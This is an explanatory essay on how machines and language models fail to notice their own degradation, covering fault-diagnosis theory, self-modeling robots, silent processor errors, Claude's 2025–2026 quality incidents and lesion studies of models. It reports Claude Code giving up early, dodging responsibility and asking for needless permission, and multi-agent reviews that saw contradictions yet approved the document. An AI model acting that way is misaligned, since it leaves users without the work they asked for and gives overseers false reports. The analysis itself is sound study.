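Suppose a system has two units, A and B, at most one of which is faulty, and each reports that the other is faulty. Only the working unit's report can be trusted, but the two reports are the same whichever unit is faulty, so nobody can tell from them which unit to replace.

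A third unit solves the problem. Let A test B, B test C and C test A, again with at most one fault. These are the possible results:

| Faulty unit | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fine | fine | fine |
| A | either | fine | faulty |
| B | faulty | either | fine |
| C | fine | faulty | either |

Each set of reports fits at most one row. If A reports "faulty", B reports "fine" and C reports "faulty", only the row for A fits, so A is faulty and its report on B is unreliable.

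In general, identifying up to t faulty units requires at least

n = 2t + 1

units. To see why 2t are too few, split them into two halves and suppose that every unit reports its own half as fine and the other half as faulty. Either half could be the faulty one, and the reports would be the same.

If at most t of 2t + 1 units are faulty, at least t + 1 are healthy. When all the units test each other, there is therefore a loop of t + 1 units in which each reports that the next is fine. The units in such a loop are either all healthy or all faulty, because a healthy unit would have reported a faulty neighbour. They can't all be faulty, since at most t units are, so they are healthy and their tests identify the faulty units elsewhere. Each unit needs at least t testers, because fewer could all be faulty.

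Finding every fault at once in a system of 14 units, up to six of them faulty, takes at least 84 tests. Preparata and colleagues also describe a design that uses 24 tests and is sure to find at least one faulty unit if there are any. Engineers can then replace that unit and test again.

The guarantee holds only if no more than t units are faulty. If every unit in a loop is faulty, they may all report that their neighbours are fine, exactly as healthy units would. Several copies of a compressed language model could check each other's sums, but they may share the same weakness if they all run from the same compressed file. The uncompressed model or a calculator would be a better tester.

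The model also assumes that healthy units never make mistakes as testers. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) describes later work that drops this assumption, as well as systems in which the units collect each other's results so that every healthy unit can identify the faulty ones. In such a system, the healthy units hold the information about a fault, which the faulty unit may never have.

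### Robots that revise a model of their own body

A robot can also detect damage by comparing what its body does with what it expected. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that did this, which they described in *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling* (2006). Nobody told the robot how its parts fitted together. It had to infer this from how its sensor readings changed when it moved its motors:

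1. The robot makes a movement and records what its sensors register.
2. Its software generates several candidate models of the body that would explain the readings.
3. It looks for a movement about which the candidates disagree, because the result will rule some of them out.
4. After several rounds, it uses the best model to work out a way of walking, and then tries it.

When the researchers removed part of a leg, the old model no longer predicted the sensor readings. The robot revised the model to fit its altered body and used the new version to find a different gait.

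More recent robots build such models from camera images. In *Full-body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies* (2022), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a network to predict which points in space a robot arm would occupy for any joint positions. The model was accurate to about 1 percent of the arm's workspace. Because the model predicts the arm's whole shape, a mismatch with the camera images can show both that the arm is damaged and where.

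These robots have the model from before the damage as a baseline, and they get information about their current state from sensors that still work. A broken camera would be harder to handle because its images would conflict with the model even though the arm was intact. The robot would need another sensor to tell a broken camera from a damaged arm.

### A robot that adapts without a diagnosis

A robot can recover from damage without diagnosing it. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) argue that self-diagnosis requires expensive sensors and often goes wrong, and that engineers can't foresee every kind of damage. They instead gave a six-legged robot a large collection of possible gaits and a method for searching them quickly.

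The researchers built the collection of gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground, using five levels per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. The program then searched for the fastest gait of each type. After 40 million trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, it had found gaits for about 13,000 of the types, each with a predicted speed.

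If the robot detects a fall in its performance, it tries the gait with the best prospects, measures its speed with an onboard depth camera, and updates its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. Leaving out measurement noise, the update after one trial is

new prediction for x = simulated speed of x + k × (measured speed of y − simulated speed of y),

where y is the gait it has just tried and k is the similarity between x and y, from 0 to 1. Suppose the simulation predicted 0.30 metres per second for y, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.28 drops to 0.08. One with a similarity of 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.27 drops only to about 0.25, so it becomes a better candidate. One failed trial can thus rule out a whole family of gaits.

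The search also somewhat favors types of gait whose speed is still uncertain. It stops when the robot has found a gait that reaches at least 90 percent of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

Cully and colleagues compared the resulting gaits with a standard hand-designed one. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
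| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

When a robot had damaged or missing legs, the search typically took about a minute and eight trials. The method also worked for 14 kinds of joint damage to a robot arm, usually within 30 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor to this method. It relies on the fact that some of an intact robot's good gaits still work after damage, at least in complex robots such as those with many legs.

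These experiments are strong evidence that a machine can compensate for a loss without identifying it, but weaker evidence that it can detect one, because the researchers ran the search in every condition, including on the undamaged robot. The robot's updated predictions contain some information about the damage. After it lost a leg, the types of gait still predicted to be fast were mostly those that used that leg least. An engineer could guess from these predictions which leg was missing, but the robot uses them only to choose how to walk.

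The same search also helped the robot, damaged or not, to walk on slopes. This makes the search more useful, but it also means the robot responds to a steep hill and a broken leg in the same way. It detects that its usual gait is slow but cannot tell whether the cause is in its body or in the ground.

### Processors that make mistakes without an alarm

A faulty processor core (one of the units in a processor that carry out instructions) can keep running but sometimes compute the wrong result, though engineers often assume that a broken processor will crash or raise an error. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. The cores had passed the manufacturer's tests, and some went wrong only on particular instructions.

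One of these cores made a consistent error in encryption. When it decrypted a file it had encrypted, it recovered the original, because the second error undid the first. Any other core that decrypted the file got gibberish. A self-test that encrypted and decrypted on the same core would therefore have passed every time. The fault showed up only when a different core did one of the two steps, much as a healthy unit exposes a faulty one in the model from the 1960s.

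Data from other companies suggest that the problem occurs widely but affects few processors. Dixit and colleagues at Meta, in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), traced missing data to a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Researchers working with Alibaba tested more than a million processors for *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) and found this kind of fault in about 36 of every 100,000.

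Running every calculation on two cores would expose most of these errors, but it would double the computation, and a disagreement doesn't show which core is wrong. Identifying the faulty core takes a third core or a known answer. Engineers therefore rely largely on periodic tests with known answers, which can miss a core that fails only on a rare combination of instruction and data.

### The faults that degraded Claude in 2025

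The infrastructure bugs that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were also silent, in that the service kept returning answers. Anthropic found three overlapping faults:

- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. After a routine change to how the company spread its traffic on August 29, the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour.
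- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a faulty setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply.
- **Dropped tokens.** New code for choosing tokens, also deployed in late August, exposed the bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. It was an older fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

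About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a message went to the wrong server, the system tended to send that user's later messages there too. Others noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

The dropped tokens are an example of how one fix can hide another fault. Anthropic noticed a similar problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been masking the compiler bug. That bug came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

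Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

A rough calculation shows why an ordinary evaluation could miss the routing fault in its early weeks. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the healthy model gets 80 percent right. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls to 79.4 percent. Chance typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. If 16 percent of requests go to the wrong server, the score could fall as low as 67 percent. Anyone would notice that drop, but it would appear only if the test went through the affected servers while the fault was at its worst. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously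 on the systems that serve its users.

Another reason its evaluations missed the problem, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, such as a stray word in a reply. This helps the user but hides the fault from a test that scores only the final answer. If Claude had mentioned the stray word each time, engineers could have counted the reports. Anthropic added a simpler monitor, a test for unexpected characters that its engineers run before deploying a change.

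### Claude Code in 2026

A similar decline followed in spring 2026, again without any damage to the model's weights. Anthropic identified three causes, one of which was the bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. The company had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code on March 4 to make it faster, and on April 16 it had added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses.

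The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The instruction about length had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3 percent drop in one evaluation only when it ran a broader set, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

Users reported much larger declines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the head of the security company TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable to the 3 percent, which concerns a single change on a single evaluation. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode, in which the new Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security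 flaw in 52 percent of tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51 percent, so those tests provide little evidence of a decline.

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she analyzed more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool uses. She counted how often Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. The count rose from zero in early March to around ten a day afterwards.

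Claude wrote the report on these logs, as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out. The report argued that Claude now thought less deeply and often edited code before fully reading it. A model can therefore describe a decline in its own product line if someone gives it months of records. This knowledge comes from an outside baseline, and another company's model could have written the same report from the same logs. Some of the report's conclusions may also be wrong. Anthropic had changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, so the visible reasoning may not reflect how much the model did. Laurenzo also dated the decline to February, before the earliest change that Anthropic identified.

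Anthropic later gave two of its models the code change that had introduced the deletion bug, along with the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. Opus 4.6 was one of the models the bug had affected, but both models were reviewing code, not answering questions about their own condition. Similarly, the Qwen model that repaired a damaged copy of itself was examining a file.

### Decline within a long session

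The deletion bug made long sessions worse because information was missing, but models can also do worse in long sessions when everything they need is still there. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) by giving five models problems in mathematics, coding and question answering, with extra text between each problem's material and the question.

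Even when the models could repeat the relevant passage perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the text grew longer, well within their officially supported lengths. It also fell when the extra text was only blank space, so distracting content can't be the whole explanation. Asking a model to recite the relevant passage before solving the problem helped, because it put the passage next to the question again.

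Real conversations add other difficulties. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. On average, the models performed 39 percent worse when the instructions came in pieces. They often guessed at a solution too early and then relied on the guess. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, since developers have worked hard on long sessions.

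The researchers didn't ask the models in either experiment whether they noticed the decline. The closest evidence comes from Barkan and colleagues, who found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident during long software repairs, but those tasks weren't designed to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. A cleaner test would ask a model the same question early and late in a session, record its stated confidence each time, and check whether its confidence falls with its accuracy.

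A separate program could easily do some of this monitoring. It can count the tokens in a session exactly, and developers can measure in advance how accuracy falls as sessions get longer. The program could then signal when the model should recite the relevant material or start a new session. The model would rely on an outside baseline, as the six-legged robot relies on a map from a simulation.

### Whether a warning light is aware

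If awareness of loss means only having usable information about it, a car with an oil-pressure warning light might seem to qualify. Many people would conclude from this that the definition is too weak. The four questions from the opening section show how much the light has in common with the other systems and what it lacks.

| System | Trace of the loss | Effect on behaviour | Report | Recognition as its own loss |
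|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with an oil-pressure light | Low pressure at a sensor | None, if there is only a light | Yes | No |
| Three units in a loop | Conflicting test results | Only if a repair follows | Yes, it identifies the unit | Partly |
| Four-legged robot with a body model | Unexpected sensor readings | A new gait | A revised model that engineers can read | Largely |
| Six-legged robot with a map of gaits | Lower speed | A new gait | No report of damage | No |
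| Faulty processor core | Wrong results | No protective effect | No | No |
| Claude during the 2025 faults | Stray words in some replies | Recovery from some mistakes | None described | None described |
| Claude Code with deleted reasoning | Gaps in its context | Forgetfulness and repetition | None described | None described |
| Language model in a long session | Falling accuracy | Unclear | Not tested directly | Not tested directly |

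The car's light fails the last test because it has a fixed threshold for one quantity. It comes on the same way whether the engine has lost oil, was badly built or has a broken sensor. The three units do better because their results show which part is at fault, but a unit that never worked would produce the same results as one that broke yesterday. The four-legged robot comes closest to passing because it models its own body, and the difference between its old and new models records what it has lost. However, the method doesn't require the robot to compare them.

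The car therefore meets this definition to a small degree, and a phone that tracks its battery meets it more fully. That is reasonable, since the definition doesn't cover feeling. People usually find the car's light too limited in range. It covers one fault that an engineer foresaw, whereas a person who feels unwell can notice many kinds of trouble, look for the cause and change plans. A language model with similar range to a person would be far more useful than the light.

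Another advantage of a simple monitor is that people can check it. When a driver starts a car, the warning lights usually come on briefly to show that they work. Without this check, the driver couldn't tell whether an unlit warning light meant that the engine was healthy or that the bulb was dead.

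## How far the comparison with human unawareness holds

On the comparator account, a stroke patient with anosognosia has lost a monitor that would have registered a motionless arm before the stroke. Izawa and colleagues think language models differ because they "likely never developed" the monitoring circuits that brain damage destroys in patients. Their results fit this view, since the uncompressed models couldn't reliably report their condition either, so compression had no such ability to remove.

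Some models can detect a concept injected into their activations, so they have a monitor that damage could break. Researchers could measure how often an intact model detects injected concepts, then compress the model and measure again. If detection fell along with the model's other abilities, the model would have lost a monitor much as the patient did. The injection and quantization experiments described so far did not include this comparison.

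### An old record or no record

An Alzheimer's patient who says her memory is good may be relying on a record that was once correct. If so, her error is predictable: she should describe roughly the memory she had before the disease. A compressed language model has no record of its earlier ability unless someone supplied one, so its errors about itself need not be biased towards that ability. Its self-assessments may instead depend on how hard a question looks, or repeat what people have written about similar models.

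Damaged models tend to overestimate themselves, but intact models do too. Only the error beyond what the original model made before the damage could reflect unawareness of it, just as a patient's error has to be compared with that of healthy people.

The closest machine equivalent of an outdated self-image is the Llama model that was trained further after it had learned something about its own agreeableness. Its predictions about how agreeable it would be still partly described its behaviour before that training. But agreeableness is a tendency, and nobody has shown the same effect for a lost ability.

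### Unaware of one loss but not another

Some patients know that they are blind but not that they are paralysed, and others show the reverse. Izawa and colleagues see a parallel in their trained models, which could correctly report their bit-width but not whether they were abnormal.

The parallel is loose. The patients differ in which deficit they recognise, whereas the models were trained on only one of two questions about the same change, and answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. They are more like someone who has memorised the name of their illness without learning what it does. A closer match would be a model that had lost its ability in both French and arithmetic but could report only one of the losses.

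### Watching a film and reading one's own answers

Some stroke patients became aware of their paralysis by watching film of their own failed movements, but compressed models did not consistently benefit from reading their own answers. Izawa and colleagues conclude that a model's activations are a more promising source of awareness than its output.

Their experiment doesn't quite support that contrast, because the film was much clearer evidence than the models' answers. Anyone watching the film can see that the arm stays still when the examiner asks the patient to move it. The compressed models' answers looked almost the same as the originals', and even a trained classifier could hardly tell them apart. A closer equivalent would have been a film of the patient sitting with both hands in her lap, which probably wouldn't have helped her.

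A better test would give a badly damaged model questions it used to get right, along with its new answers and their marks. Some healthy models already become more cautious after seeing a record of their failures. Even this test would differ from the patient's case, because the model would have to read the evidence with the same damaged weights that produced the answers, whereas the patient watched the film with working eyes and an intact idea of what a moving arm looks like.

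Patients also often do better when asked about someone else with the same paralysis. Language models have shown no comparable gap. When Song and colleagues asked models to judge sampling temperature from text, the models did no better than chance, whether they were judging their own temperature or another model's.

### Denials that were there before the damage

A stroke patient who says her arm is fine would have been right the day before the stroke. A language model may also give the same reassuring answer before and after damage, but often because its developers trained it to deny having inner states. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals made the model report far more of the injected concepts, so it had usable information about them during at least some of its denials.

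A model's denial that it is impaired may be a phrase it learned in training, whereas nobody trains patients to deny their paralysis. Patients' denials also tend to be detailed, like that of the woman who slapped one hand with the other and said she had clapped. Detail does not reliably distinguish a sincere mistake from a trained phrase, however, because models invent details too, as Gemini did when it described reading its poem aloud. Comparing the damaged model's answer with an undamaged copy's is more useful, because if both give the same denial, the damage did not cause it.

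### A dementia test for chatbots

In December 2024 the medical journal BMJ published a paper in which Roy Dayan, a neurologist in Jerusalem, and his colleagues gave chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which doctors use to screen for dementia. The test includes drawing a clock face that shows a given time, subtracting seven repeatedly from 100, and remembering a list of words. The maximum score is 30, and 26 or more counts as normal.

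ChatGPT 4o scored 26 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16, according to Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*. Most of the chatbots did well on naming, attention and language, but all did badly on visual and executive tasks. The paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Age against the machine*, states that apart from ChatGPT 4o, almost all the models showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots tend to do worse, as older patients do. The press release from BMJ Group (2024) adds that neurologists may soon be treating "virtual patients".

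The paper "Age against the machine" was partly a joke and appeared in the journal's Christmas issue. Dayan later replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally. He said the aim was to show how human thinking differs from the way language models process information, and to question claims that these models could replace doctors.

Even so, the comparison with ageing is wrong, and the error matters for any test of degradation. Gemini 1.0 was older only in the sense that Google had finished it earlier. A stored model's weights do not wear out, so the model, run in the same way, would have scored about the same 16 points on the day of its release. In the notation from the opening section, A₀ and A₁ are both 16, so the degradation is zero, and the ten-point gap between Gemini 1.0 and ChatGPT 4o is a difference between two products.

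In a letter to the journal, Aaron Sterling, who runs a medical data company, and Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford made the related criticism that Dayan and colleagues had not repeated the test over time. They suggested testing models again after major updates, which would show whether the service people use had got worse. But if an update replaced the model, a lower score would not mean that any one model had declined.

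Another critic, Aya Awwad of Mass General Hospital, asked why anyone would judge a text-based system on spatial reasoning, since its medical uses mostly involve text. Her point is fair for a system that summarises medical papers, but weaker for one that doctors might ask to interpret a drawing or a scan, where a fixed limit can do as much harm as a decline. Dayan replied that his team had deliberately questioned the chatbots as they would question people.

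The companies have since replaced the models that Dayan and colleagues tested, so the scores describe systems that few people still use. Even if the models were current, the scores would reveal little about self-knowledge, because the researchers did not ask each chatbot to predict its score or to say whether the clock it had just drawn was correct.

### Artificial aphasias

Lesion experiments are a better comparison because researchers can test the same model before and after damage. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. In Broca's aphasia, speech is short and effortful and lacks many grammatical words, though the person understands fairly well. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech flows easily but carries little meaning, and the person understands others poorly.

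In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion weights each by setting a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Each damaged model then described things, answered questions and repeated sentences. The researchers compared the resulting 112,426 outputs with 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

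They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both with the test from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025). The test covers symptoms visible in written text, such as missing grammatical words or failed repetition.

Every symptom on the list turned up in the damaged models, but in very different proportions.

| Symptom | Human samples | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
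| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. Roll and colleagues used a correlation called φ to measure how often two symptoms occur together. It is 0 when the two coincide only as often as chance predicts. If each of two symptoms appears in 30 of 100 texts, chance predicts that 9 texts will contain both, and a φ of 0.2 means that about 13 do. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms exceeded 0.2 in the human samples, compared with three in the models.

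None of the 255 model texts in that set fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with 50 of the 306 human texts. The rule for assigning a type was strict, since most human texts failed it too, but at the human rate about 42 of the model texts would have passed.

Some of the difference in repetition between the models and people comes from how the models generated text. Roll and colleagues had them always pick the most probable next token, which encourages loops. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several undamaged models also loop under this rule unless a penalty discourages repetition. The rule wouldn't explain why the models so rarely had trouble finding words.

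### Text that looks like a patient's

*Language Impairment as a Lens* also shows how easily a machine failure can be mistaken for aphasia. For the paper, human experts examined text from earlier methods intended to make models aphasic and judged it to be "model scrambles", such as stray brackets, endless loops and stock apologies. One of those methods had classified its outputs by how closely their wording resembled patients' speech, which could not be used to identify a type of failure that no patient has.

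The researchers therefore trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia and on 259 scrambles. They used it to search for damage that would produce aphasia-like text:

1. Switch off each attention head alone, and rank the heads by how aphasic the classifier considers the resulting answer.
2. Switch off heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target type a probability above 50 percent.
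3. Restore any heads that turn out to be unnecessary.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and the rest produced scrambled text. In a test on seven of the models, experts agreed with the classifier on 90 percent of the lesioned answers. So models can produce text that specialists would accept as aphasic. But the search selected each lesion for that resemblance, whereas strokes are not selected for the symptoms they cause.

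Further tests suggest that the resemblance is limited. The lesions meant to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia damaged the models' language in general, but only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts showed the intended type. In a patient, Broca's aphasia doesn't become a different disorder when the topic changes. Restoring one of the disabled heads usually ended the models' aphasia-like speech, but 80 percent of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13 percent resembled healthy speech.

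Adding a direction to an intact model's activations worked better. The researchers calculated this direction by subtracting the average activations for healthy speakers' transcripts from those for patients' transcripts. At least one of two experts recognised the intended type in about two thirds of the answers to new prompts, excluding scrambles. But these models had no lesion, so an undamaged network can produce the same kind of speech when its activations are altered.

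The classifier recognised 254 of 255 scrambles like those in its training data, but only about half of the scrambles that this second method produced. It can therefore still misclassify a new kind of machine failure as a human disorder.

One of the lesioned models also showed behavior that looks like anosognosia. With 101 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat said it knew the story of Cinderella and then produced only "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." However, the researchers had discarded lesions after which the model said it didn't know the story, so their search required this answer. The answer may also have been true, since someone with Broca's aphasia can know a story and be unable to tell it.

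Researchers still disagree about how closely damaged models resemble human patients. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens*, Yang and colleagues damaged models that process both images and text, and reproduced the full pattern of errors that individual patients made when naming pictures. Damage to late layers made those models invent words. Roll and colleagues, using text alone, found invented words mostly after damage to early layers. Both results may be right, since the models and tasks differed, but they give little reason to treat a layer as the counterpart of a brain area.

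The best evidence of a real similarity is the order in which abilities fail, which Wang and Bagci compared with semantic dementia. They note that much simpler artificial networks also lose unfamiliar knowledge first, wherever researchers damage them. This suggests a general, shared cause. Any network that learns common things more securely than rare ones may lose the rare ones first, so a brain and a language model could show the same pattern even if they store knowledge differently. The pattern has no direct bearing on whether either can detect the loss.

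### Whether "anosognosia" is the right word

Neurologists use "anosognosia" for several conditions that probably have different causes. It covers both patients who forget every correction and patients whose brains never register the error. If the word refers to a pattern, whatever the mechanism, a machine could show that pattern too. The Qwen3-32B model studied by Izawa and colleagues comes close. At 4 bits it lost ability but hardly changed its reports about itself, although the activations of at least one 4-bit copy carried a clear trace of the compression. That information never reached the reports, much as some patients deny their paralysis but act as though they know about it.

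The word has also been useful in research, since treatments for patients gave Izawa and colleagues the idea of showing models their own answers.

In anosognosia, however, the damage itself causes the unawareness. Compression explains why the models lost ability but not why they failed to report the loss, because the uncompressed originals were just as unable to report their condition. A system that could never report its condition does not have anosognosia when it degrades.

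A patient who denies her impairment has a false belief, and she may fall because she acts on it. When a model denies an impairment, its answer may not express a belief. It may be a phrase copied from its training text, or a continuation that suits the wording of the question. Inconsistent answers alone don't show that a model lacks a belief, since patients' answers also change with the wording and don't always match their behaviour. But the patient's earlier statements about her arm depended on the arm's condition, and nobody has shown that a language model's statements about its compression depend on the compression.

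*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) argues that a failure it observed in AI systems resembles anosodiaphoria, in which patients acknowledge a deficit but seem not to care, more than anosognosia. Fukui, a psychiatrist, gave ten systems long documents that contained contradictions between distant sections. When five agents each reviewed one part and the system merged their reviews into one report, detection fell by at least two thirds compared with a single agent reading everything. This failure appeared in some runs, where the agents described the problem accurately in answers that Fukui collected privately, yet the final report approved the document.

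Neither word fits well, because the fault was in the document, not in the system that reviewed it. The evidence for the pattern is also thin. Fukui tried to count such cases with an automated judge, but only 17 to 50 percent of its flags were correct, depending on the prompt, so the claim rests mainly on his reading of particular runs.

The argument from causation seems decisive for today's compressed models. The term "unreported degradation" describes them accurately without implying that there is a patient. Roll and colleagues similarly warn that people could mistake "aphasia" in a model for a medical or cognitive state, and they use the symptom names only to describe text.

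"Anosognosia" would fit a machine that once reported its own losses correctly and stopped because of damage. An engineer could train a model to report when its arithmetic gets worse, confirm that the reports match its real scores, and then damage the parts that produce the arithmetic and the reports. If the model still reported that its arithmetic was fine, but would have reported the same loss had the parts that produce the reports been intact, the damage would have caused both the deficit and the unawareness.
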